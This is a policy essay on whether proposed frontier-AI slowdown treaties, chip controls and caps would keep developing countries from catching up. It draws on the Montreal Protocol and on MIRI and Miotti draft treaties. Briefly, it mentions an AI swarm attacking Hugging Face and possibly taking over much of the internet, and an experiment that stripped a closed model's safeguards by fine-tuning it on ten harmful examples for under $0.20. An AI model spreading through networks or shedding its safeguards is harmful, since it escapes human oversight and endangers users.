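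But a pause that a company chooses and can end is weak evidence about a treaty. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. A treaty matters most when a leader wants to continue and other countries think it should stop, and none of the pauses tested that. The pauses also don't show that the companies would accept a long halt. In the same November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

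The pauses were also short compared with the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. Even if Chinese developers had lost no time, a six-week delay would have used up only about a fifth of that lead.

ChinaTalk also doubts that followers would keep up their speed under a rule that slowed only the leaders. Chinese companies learn from American models, published methods and leaked ideas. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back every new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap in ability might not shrink.

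This matters for proposals that would delay the release of models but not their development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends such a delay and compares it to testing new drugs before they reach pharmacies. For latecomers, this would be one of the worst ways to slow down, because the leaders could keep improving their models and using them privately while customers and competitors waited.

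A limit on how leading companies use their new models would be fairer. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. At first, the wait would apply only to companies that already have such models.

The claim about effect is therefore weak against rules that slow the leaders' own progress, but much stronger against release delays and treaties that let the leaders keep models nobody else may build. The pauses are also slight evidence against the claim about intent, because the companies gave something up. They don't affect the claim about procedure, since the companies set the terms themselves.

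### Development comes from using AI

A country might lose little by never training a frontier model. Grigorian, writing for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues that governments with little money for AI industrial policy can still adopt AI if they govern better and make it easier for businesses to use it productively. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, saying that the real gains come from "adoption and diffusion". The article concludes that racing to build the biggest model would be pointless for low- and middle-income countries.

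The World Bank's estimates support the defenders. AI could raise the productivity of jobs by 16.2 percent in developing countries and 18.7 percent in advanced economies if countries put the right policies in place, according to The National's *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026). The bank warns that countries without those policies may fall further behind.

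Adopting AI also takes more than a subscription: according to an earlier article in The National, countries need data centres, stable power and capable institutions, none of which they can buy ready-made. The case for adoption therefore supports a cap on giant training runs much better than it supports chip controls or limits on access. A Brazilian bank that wants chips to run an existing model is adopting AI, as Grigorian recommends, and the American licence rule makes that harder.

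Critics reply that countries which only adopt AI will depend on their suppliers. Buying from several suppliers, as the World Bank advises, would make a ministry less dependent on any one company or government, but it would help less if the United States and China both restricted their best models.

Suppliers have their own reasons to recommend adoption. *Bridging digital gap to be decisive factor in global AI competition*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, welcomed the World Bank report and called China's approach to AI the most practical entry point for developing economies. This may be good advice, since many Chinese models are cheap and have open weights, but following it would also bring Chinese companies more users.

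British free traders gave Germany similar advice in Friedrich List's time. The World Bank's advice differs in that it ends with countries building AI themselves. It tells them to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and then advance towards the frontier, and cites the UAE and Saudi Arabia as countries that have moved from adopting AI to advancing it. The bank doesn't sell AI models, although the United States is its largest shareholder.

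Even good advice against building a frontier model is not a reason to forbid it. If training such a model would be foolish for Kenya, Kenya has no reason to try and a ban is unnecessary. If it later becomes sensible, the advice no longer applies, and defenders of the ban would have to justify it by the danger instead.

Adoption may also not be enough if AI became extremely powerful. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* says "the old ladder is being pulled up" because AI is shifting the advantage in trade from cheap labour to data, algorithms and digital infrastructure. On this view, AI removes the means of catching up with or without safety rules.

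In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) takes a middle position. He argues that if AI-driven machines come to produce most economic growth, which he does not predict, poor countries should help their companies accumulate them, because whoever owns the machines gets rich. A Bangladeshi clothing company could profit from owning robots even if nobody in Bangladesh had trained a frontier model. Restrictions on exports of chips and robots could then hurt Bangladesh much more than a cap on training.

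Narayanan expects AI mostly to help workers, not replace them. Defenders of strict limits who fear superintelligence cannot easily rely on that expectation. AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could probably also do much of the work that poor countries sell, and countries that used AI without building it might do badly. The case for adoption therefore best answers the claim about effect if AI remains fairly modest, but the case for strict limits is also weakest under that condition. The case for adoption doesn't address intent or procedure.

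### Self-interest does not make an argument false

Anthropic's warnings about AI may be true even if the rules it wants would help it stay ahead. People who don't sell AI models have also found evidence of danger. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Abungu was arguing for concern years before the attack.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Global Times commentary that accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". By the same principle, this accusation isn't false just because China would benefit if others believed it.

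Still, self-interest is a good reason not to let a company write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks this matters even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In his newsletter of the same day, *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts Amodei's comparison of AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to supervisors when governments can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is not backed by such penalties.

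President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. On that theory, companies seek rules that they can tolerate but their competitors may not be able to.

A company can be right that a rule is needed and still propose bad details. Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't settle whether a threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, whether existing models should be exempt, or who should choose the evaluators. These choices could be worth a great deal to Anthropic. Defenders are right that self-interest doesn't refute a warning, but it is still a reason to be suspicious of the details. Their reply also doesn't weaken the claim about procedure.

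### What Amodei's essay concedes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants to gain perhaps an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. His reasons are that AI is starting to help build its own successors and that, he fears, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

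Amodei also says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In his essay, he urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. To preserve that lead, he would deny China advanced chips and stop companies in authoritarian countries from training their models on American ones without permission. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and controls on chipmaking equipment.

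In these passages, Amodei is mainly reassuring Trump and others who fear that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. He isn't replying to the concerns of late-developing countries such as Bangladesh or Kenya.

He concedes most of the objection in China's case, though. If the leader slows down and the gap must not shrink, the follower has to slow down too. Suppose the leader in the toy model cuts its yearly gain from 10 points to 5. If 5 of the follower's 12 points come from the leader's work and also fall by half, the follower still gains 9.5 points a year and catches up in about nine years instead of 20. To keep the gap from shrinking, the leader would have to deliberately cut the follower's yearly gain by another 4.5 points, for example through chip controls.

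Amodei's reason for this is that he thinks powerful AI would be dangerous in the hands of authoritarian governments. Under the full objection, an unequal rule is acceptable if it averts a grave danger. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", although he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

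Even if Bauschard is wrong, the danger would justify only the lead needed to deter an attack or avoid domination. A lead "as large as possible" has no such limit, so it fails the condition that no more equal rule would be enough.

The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls would make China slow down. It cites a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two countries. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. If so, sharing evidence of AI incidents with Beijing might help more than tighter controls, yet the essay devotes one sentence to sharing evidence and three paragraphs to chips. The model is very simple, and a country without enough chips may be unable to sprint regardless of its fears, but the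 model suggests a less unequal way to slow the race.

China would also find it hard to check whether American companies had kept their side of an agreement, because from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering questions. China would be accepting the loss of a known number of chips in return for a slowdown it couldn't easily verify.

These passages are weak evidence of an intent to hold back most developing countries, because nothing in them suggests that Amodei wants to keep India or Kenya behind. The effect on those countries could still be serious, because controls aimed at China can spread to other countries, as Brazil found. The promise about "commercial advantage" seems to mean that companies slowing down together would not lose customers to one another. That would keep today's leading companies in their places even if nobody meant to keep newcomers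 out.

Amodei's essay barely answers the claim about procedure. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, but the companies that would agree on limits are those already at the frontier, and none of them is Indian or Brazilian. India and Brazil are both democracies and could join the later talks between governments if the others included them. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns that countries outside the contest between the United States and China could have less influence over the rules. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a speed limit, an Indian developer that later reached the frontier might have to obey it even though India had no part in setting it.

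## Which treaty terms would meet the objection?

India and China at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol for reasons much like the ladder-pulling objection, then joined after its members agreed to pay for the switch away from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The treaty limited these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Rich countries had released most of them, while most Indian and Chinese families did not yet own a refrigerator.

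### How the Montreal Protocol won over India and China

The first version of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time but no reliable funding. Industrial countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. India and China used far less than that, while Americans used over a kilogram each. But the delay was of limited use to either country if its companies still had to pay for new chemicals and machinery afterward.

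They also had leverage, because with almost two billion people between them, they could have used more than 500,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use in 1986, without exceeding 0.3 kilograms per person.

In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries would pay for. It started with $160 million for three years, plus another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

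The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needed $2 million of new equipment but saved $300,000 in running costs, the fund would pay $1.7 million.

The London text also lets a developing country notify the treaty's secretariat if it cannot comply because it has received too little help. The other members then cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the members cannot all agree on tightening a limit, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

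Industrial countries gave up nearly all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The fund has provided more than $4 billion, and the world now uses about 98 percent less of the controlled ozone-depleting substances than in 1990.

The treaty also pressured countries to join by barring members from trading in CFCs with non-members. Technology transfer worked less well than the funding. Indian companies complained that the few foreign owners of HFC-134a, an important substitute, asked too much for a licence.

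### Why a bargain over AI is harder

Refrigerator makers used CFCs for cooling, and other gases could do that without destroying the ozone layer, so India lost very little cooling under the ban. The ban even suited DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, which expected to sell the substitutes. But the dangerous abilities of a frontier model are often the ones people want, such as finding flaws in software. A smaller model can replace it for many purposes, including translation, but not where a country needs the strongest model available.

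Fair compensation is hard to calculate because nobody knows what India would lose by never training a frontier model. Unlike the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, which an accountant can work out, that loss depends on how powerful AI becomes and what Indian companies would otherwise have built.

The ten-year delay is an even worse fit. Each tonne of CFCs did a little more damage, so the ozone layer could survive some extra use by latecomers. If a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, no country can safely have a ten-year exemption from a ban on building one. Delays make more sense for lesser duties. Cai and Guan recommend "phased governance pathways" for countries that cannot yet meet every requirement, and a small developer in Accra could reasonably get extra years before it had to pay for outside audits.

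CFCs are also easier to detect than AI training because they show up in air samples, which can't reveal what a data centre is training. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making one of the banned gases again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

### Equal limits

Miotti's draft avoids grandfathering by banning existing models above the cap as well as new ones. This would discourage the leaders from signing and would take their best models away from every hospital and bank that uses them, including those in poorer countries. The leaders would still have their data centres, experienced staff and savings.

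MIRI's draft lets owners keep their old models, but its limit on further training applies to those models too. OpenAI could therefore add no more training to one of its old models than a Brazilian company could add to a downloaded one, though OpenAI would still start from a much better model.

A treaty could also let followers reach the level that the leaders keep before the cap applies to them, as with the cap of 100 in the toy model. But the exemption would have to be based on a level of ability, not an amount of compute, because a developer using today's methods and as much compute as GPT-4 took in 2023 would get a much stronger model. Regulators would also need reliable tests to know when a follower had reached that level.

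### Access to chips and models

MIRI's draft would give members better access to AI chips than outsiders. The treaty's agency would presume approval for chip sales between members and presume denial for sales to anyone else. It would not presume approval for chipmaking equipment, even between members, but would first judge the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the treaty. As a member, Brazil could therefore expect permission to buy AI chips but not the machines for making them.

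The draft tells the agency how to treat a sale that the buyer and seller already want, but it doesn't guarantee that a sale will happen. It doesn't oblige Nvidia to sell or stop Washington from refusing a US export licence. It also gives members no right of access to models. Under its article on safety testing, members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. That clause is mainly there to protect secrets, but no other article gives members more access.

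*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways the proposed US-led partnership could share a model it had trained. Users in each participating country could send requests to the central developer, or the developer could give a copy to a licensed company in each country, which would adapt it and sell access there. A local copy is much harder to cut off but easier to steal. The proposal is for American allies, but local copies would be worth more to a country like Kenya, which has less influence in Washington if its access is cut off.

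A treaty could also prohibit sudden cut-offs like the one in June 2026. A member that cuts off foreign access to a model its companies sell might have to give notice, name the danger and accept a quick review by a body in which the affected countries have votes. This would address those countries' loss of control over their own affairs. But governments would insist on an exception for emergencies, which a supplier could invoke for almost any cut-off.

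### What happens if the benefits never arrive?

In Article VII of Miotti's draft, each country promises to work "in good-faith" towards measures that would distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. The article specifies no sum, date or recipient. Training a model above 10^24 FLOP would clearly break the treaty, but a country could attend a few meetings about sharing benefits, pay nothing, and still claim to have complied. Under the draft, members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. In the same way, the promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and to disarm in Articles IV and VI of the NPT went unmet for decades without any country having to admit a breach.

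MIRI's draft requires every member to help pay for the agency and its inspections, on a scale based on UN contributions, but payments to help countries build capacity and use safe AI are voluntary.

| Treaty or draft | What restricted countries get | What they can do if it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, as revised in 1990 | The extra costs of complying | Notify the secretariat, which holds off proceedings against them until the members meet |
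| NPT | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | Complain at review conferences, or leave |
| Miotti's draft | Good-faith work on sharing AI's benefits | Negotiate |
| MIRI's draft | Presumed approval of chip purchases | Complain to the executive council, or leave |

Only the Montreal Protocol gives a country some relief from its own obligations when the help falls short. MIRI's treaty would be especially hard to leave, even for a country that had been denied the promised benefits. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

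*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what recourse countries would have if the party controlling AI development broke an agreement. Relaxing the limits for the other countries, as the Montreal Protocol in effect does, would work badly here. If Kenya shares the fear behind the treaty, it can hardly threaten to train a dangerous model in response to a late payment.

It is safer for restricted countries to get the benefits early, in a form that is hard to take back. Chips in Nairobi, downloaded weights and trained engineers would all remain if a supplier changed its mind, but a subscription would not. Funding can also come early, as it does for the vaccine organisation Gavi, which gets some of its money through bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank helps turn these into bonds, so Gavi can spend the investors'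 money at once. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests similar bonds for AI. A data centre built with this money would already exist if a donor later broke its pledge.

### The UN's proposed fund

The same UN report sets out a plan for a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in September 2024. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly for the least developed countries, landlocked countries and small islands. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would make the decisions, with advice from independent experts.

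The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity, from 0 for those with almost none to 4 for those that train their own large models. The fund would have the modest aim of helping a group of countries rise from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a national strategy, a few trained people and some basic computing power in a university or ministry.

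If $3 billion went to 50 countries over three years, each would get $20 million a year. If a country spent all of that on chips at $2 an hour each, leaving nothing for teachers, data or electricity, it could rent about 1,100 H100s year-round, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in under four weeks. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost $140 million, more than twice the country's share for all three years. The fund could reduce dependence, but it would not make up for a rule that kept India or Brazil from the frontier.

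At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a global AI fund to support developing countries (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He called the sum "less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In July, the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a donor or a pledged sum. The fund will also soon lose its main advocate, when Guterres steps down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

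All contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop at any time. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions. A tax would be more dependable. *Position* (2026), a paper on "token taxes", proposes taxing AI by how much people use it, so that countries without chips also share in the revenue. Kenya could gain if it could tax Kenyans' use of foreign models, but the United States has already threatened tariffs while pressing India to drop its digital taxes.

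Some money for AI in poorer countries does exist outside the fund:

- The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. A year later, it was deploying a little over a tenth of it, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office in charge finances Emirati exporters, partly by lending to governments that buy from them.
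- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme hope to mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years. iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* explains that their programme coordinates other people's capital and does not fund projects outright.
- The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for work such as training models on local languages, AP's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* reports.
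- More than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

This money may do a lot of good, but none of it is payment for accepting limits on frontier AI. A country's access to it does not depend on signing a treaty. Developing countries could negotiate for funding in return for their consent to the Montreal Protocol because the same treaty contained both the limits and the funding.

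### Shared computing power

Several countries could own a cluster together instead of each renting a few chips. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that explicitly serve developing countries, with development banks helping to pay for poorer institutions' time on them. It cites the European Union's shared supercomputers as one model. It also recommends independent review, published criteria for who gets computing time, and software that users can move to another provider.

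A regional cluster could also make a cap easier to accept. MIRI's draft might require a Ghanaian university to move its AI servers to a declared data centre. The university would lose less control if that centre were in Accra and partly owned by Ghana than if it were abroad.

But the countries that pay the most will want the most control. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports on a discussion at Duke University where speakers argued that a shared pool needs rules on membership, contributions, allocation and disputes. Otherwise the largest contributors could decide who gets computing time. Even good rules would not help if the United States stopped licensing new chips for the cluster. The owners would need a promise of future supply as well as a vote on how to use the chips they already had.

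### Votes and expiry dates

In MIRI's draft, a majority of the 15-member executive council can change the compute thresholds, which takes eight votes if everyone attends. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto on the executive council, so the ten elected members could outvote them. Allowing larger training runs for a particular purpose, such as medicine, takes ten votes, so the elected members could approve an exception on their own only if all ten agreed. The five permanent members could block one with the help of one elected member. Miotti leaves the voting rules of his proposed agency to later negotiations.

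The Montreal Protocol's double majority would suit AI better, because neither the leaders nor the latecomers could change a threshold alone. This would answer the complaint about procedure. But it can be slow, and members may have to lower a cap quickly when training methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the agency's head change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the council's approval. An AI treaty could combine this power with a double majority.

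A vote is also of little use to a government that cannot judge the evidence. If Barbados has nobody who can evaluate a model, its delegate will have to rely on American or Chinese experts, so paying to train evaluators is partly a way to make votes meaningful.

Expiry dates would keep a temporary measure from becoming permanent. If a treaty lasted five years and needed a double majority to renew it, developing countries could refuse unless the leaders had kept their promises. NPT members gave up that leverage in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely. Developing countries would never have it under MIRI's draft, which has unlimited duration and a review every three years. Miotti's draft has a review at least once a year, and its ban could end if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

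If the cap had an expiry date, companies with the largest data centres could plan their next training runs for the day after it ended, and the latecomers would be behind again within months. It would be safer to keep the cap and let the exemptions expire. For example, the leaders might lose the right to use their old models after five years unless a double majority extended it.

### A single exempt developer

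Some supporters of a cap would let one international organisation go above it. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would jointly support it and share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) proposes that MAGIC also enforce the cap on everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses joint laboratories and benefit-sharing as incentives for countries to sign.

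This is attractive for a late-developing country like Bangladesh, which will probably never build a frontier model alone but could own part of the organisation that does. The cap would also limit how far any American or Chinese company could get ahead of Bangladesh's own developers.

The danger is that MAGIC would be a monopoly. Suppose the toy model's cap of 110 applies to every country, while one exempt laboratory starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year. After 20 years, every country is at 110 and the laboratory is at 300. The countries are equal to one another, but they all depend on a single supplier that also polices its potential competitors. If it raised its prices or refused to serve someone, nobody could lawfully build an alternative.

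Whether this met the objection would then depend on who controlled the laboratory. If votes were allocated by contribution, as they largely are at the World Bank, the United States would probably have the most. If each country had one vote, the leading countries would have to give their best engineers, chips and methods to an organisation they did not control, which they seem to have little reason to do. A laboratory in California or Shanghai would also be subject to its host government, whatever the terms of its charter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that centralised control of compute poses "a major risk of authoritarian control".

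Others object to the internationally owned laboratory on safety grounds. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, international ownership doesn't make building one safe. And if the laboratory can safely go beyond the cap, other countries will ask why they can't use the same methods. MIRI's draft makes exceptions for particular activities but exempts no developer.

### Conditions on chips instead of countries

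An exporter can decide whether to sell chips based on their intended use rather than the buyer's country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes allowing exports to any state whose AI regulation an international agency has certified. This meets much of the objection if poor countries can realistically get certified, and the agency could help by paying for the inspectors and training they need.

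*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building some of the checks into the chips. A chip with "attestation" can produce a signed record of what it is running, which an inspector can verify without trusting the owner. Chips might also block very large jobs that lacked such a record. Countries could then keep downloading and adapting open-weight models, while an international body similar to the IAEA oversaw the system.

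According to the paper, closing the weights probably would not solve the safety problem. In one experiment it cites, researchers broke a closed model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A company can still stop offering that kind of training on a closed model, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

Older chips have no hardware checks and will remain in use for years, and small models can run on ordinary laptops. Hardware checks would therefore be much better at detecting a huge secret training run than at stopping someone from misusing a small open model.

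They could also create a new form of dependence. Some of the mechanisms in the paper would let a chip confirm its location and work only in approved countries. If the US government alone chose those countries, it could shut down a data centre in São Paulo as quickly as Anthropic shut down Fable 5. Brazil would have good reason to refuse such chips unless an agency in which it had a vote set the rules and nobody could disable the chips without that agency's consent.
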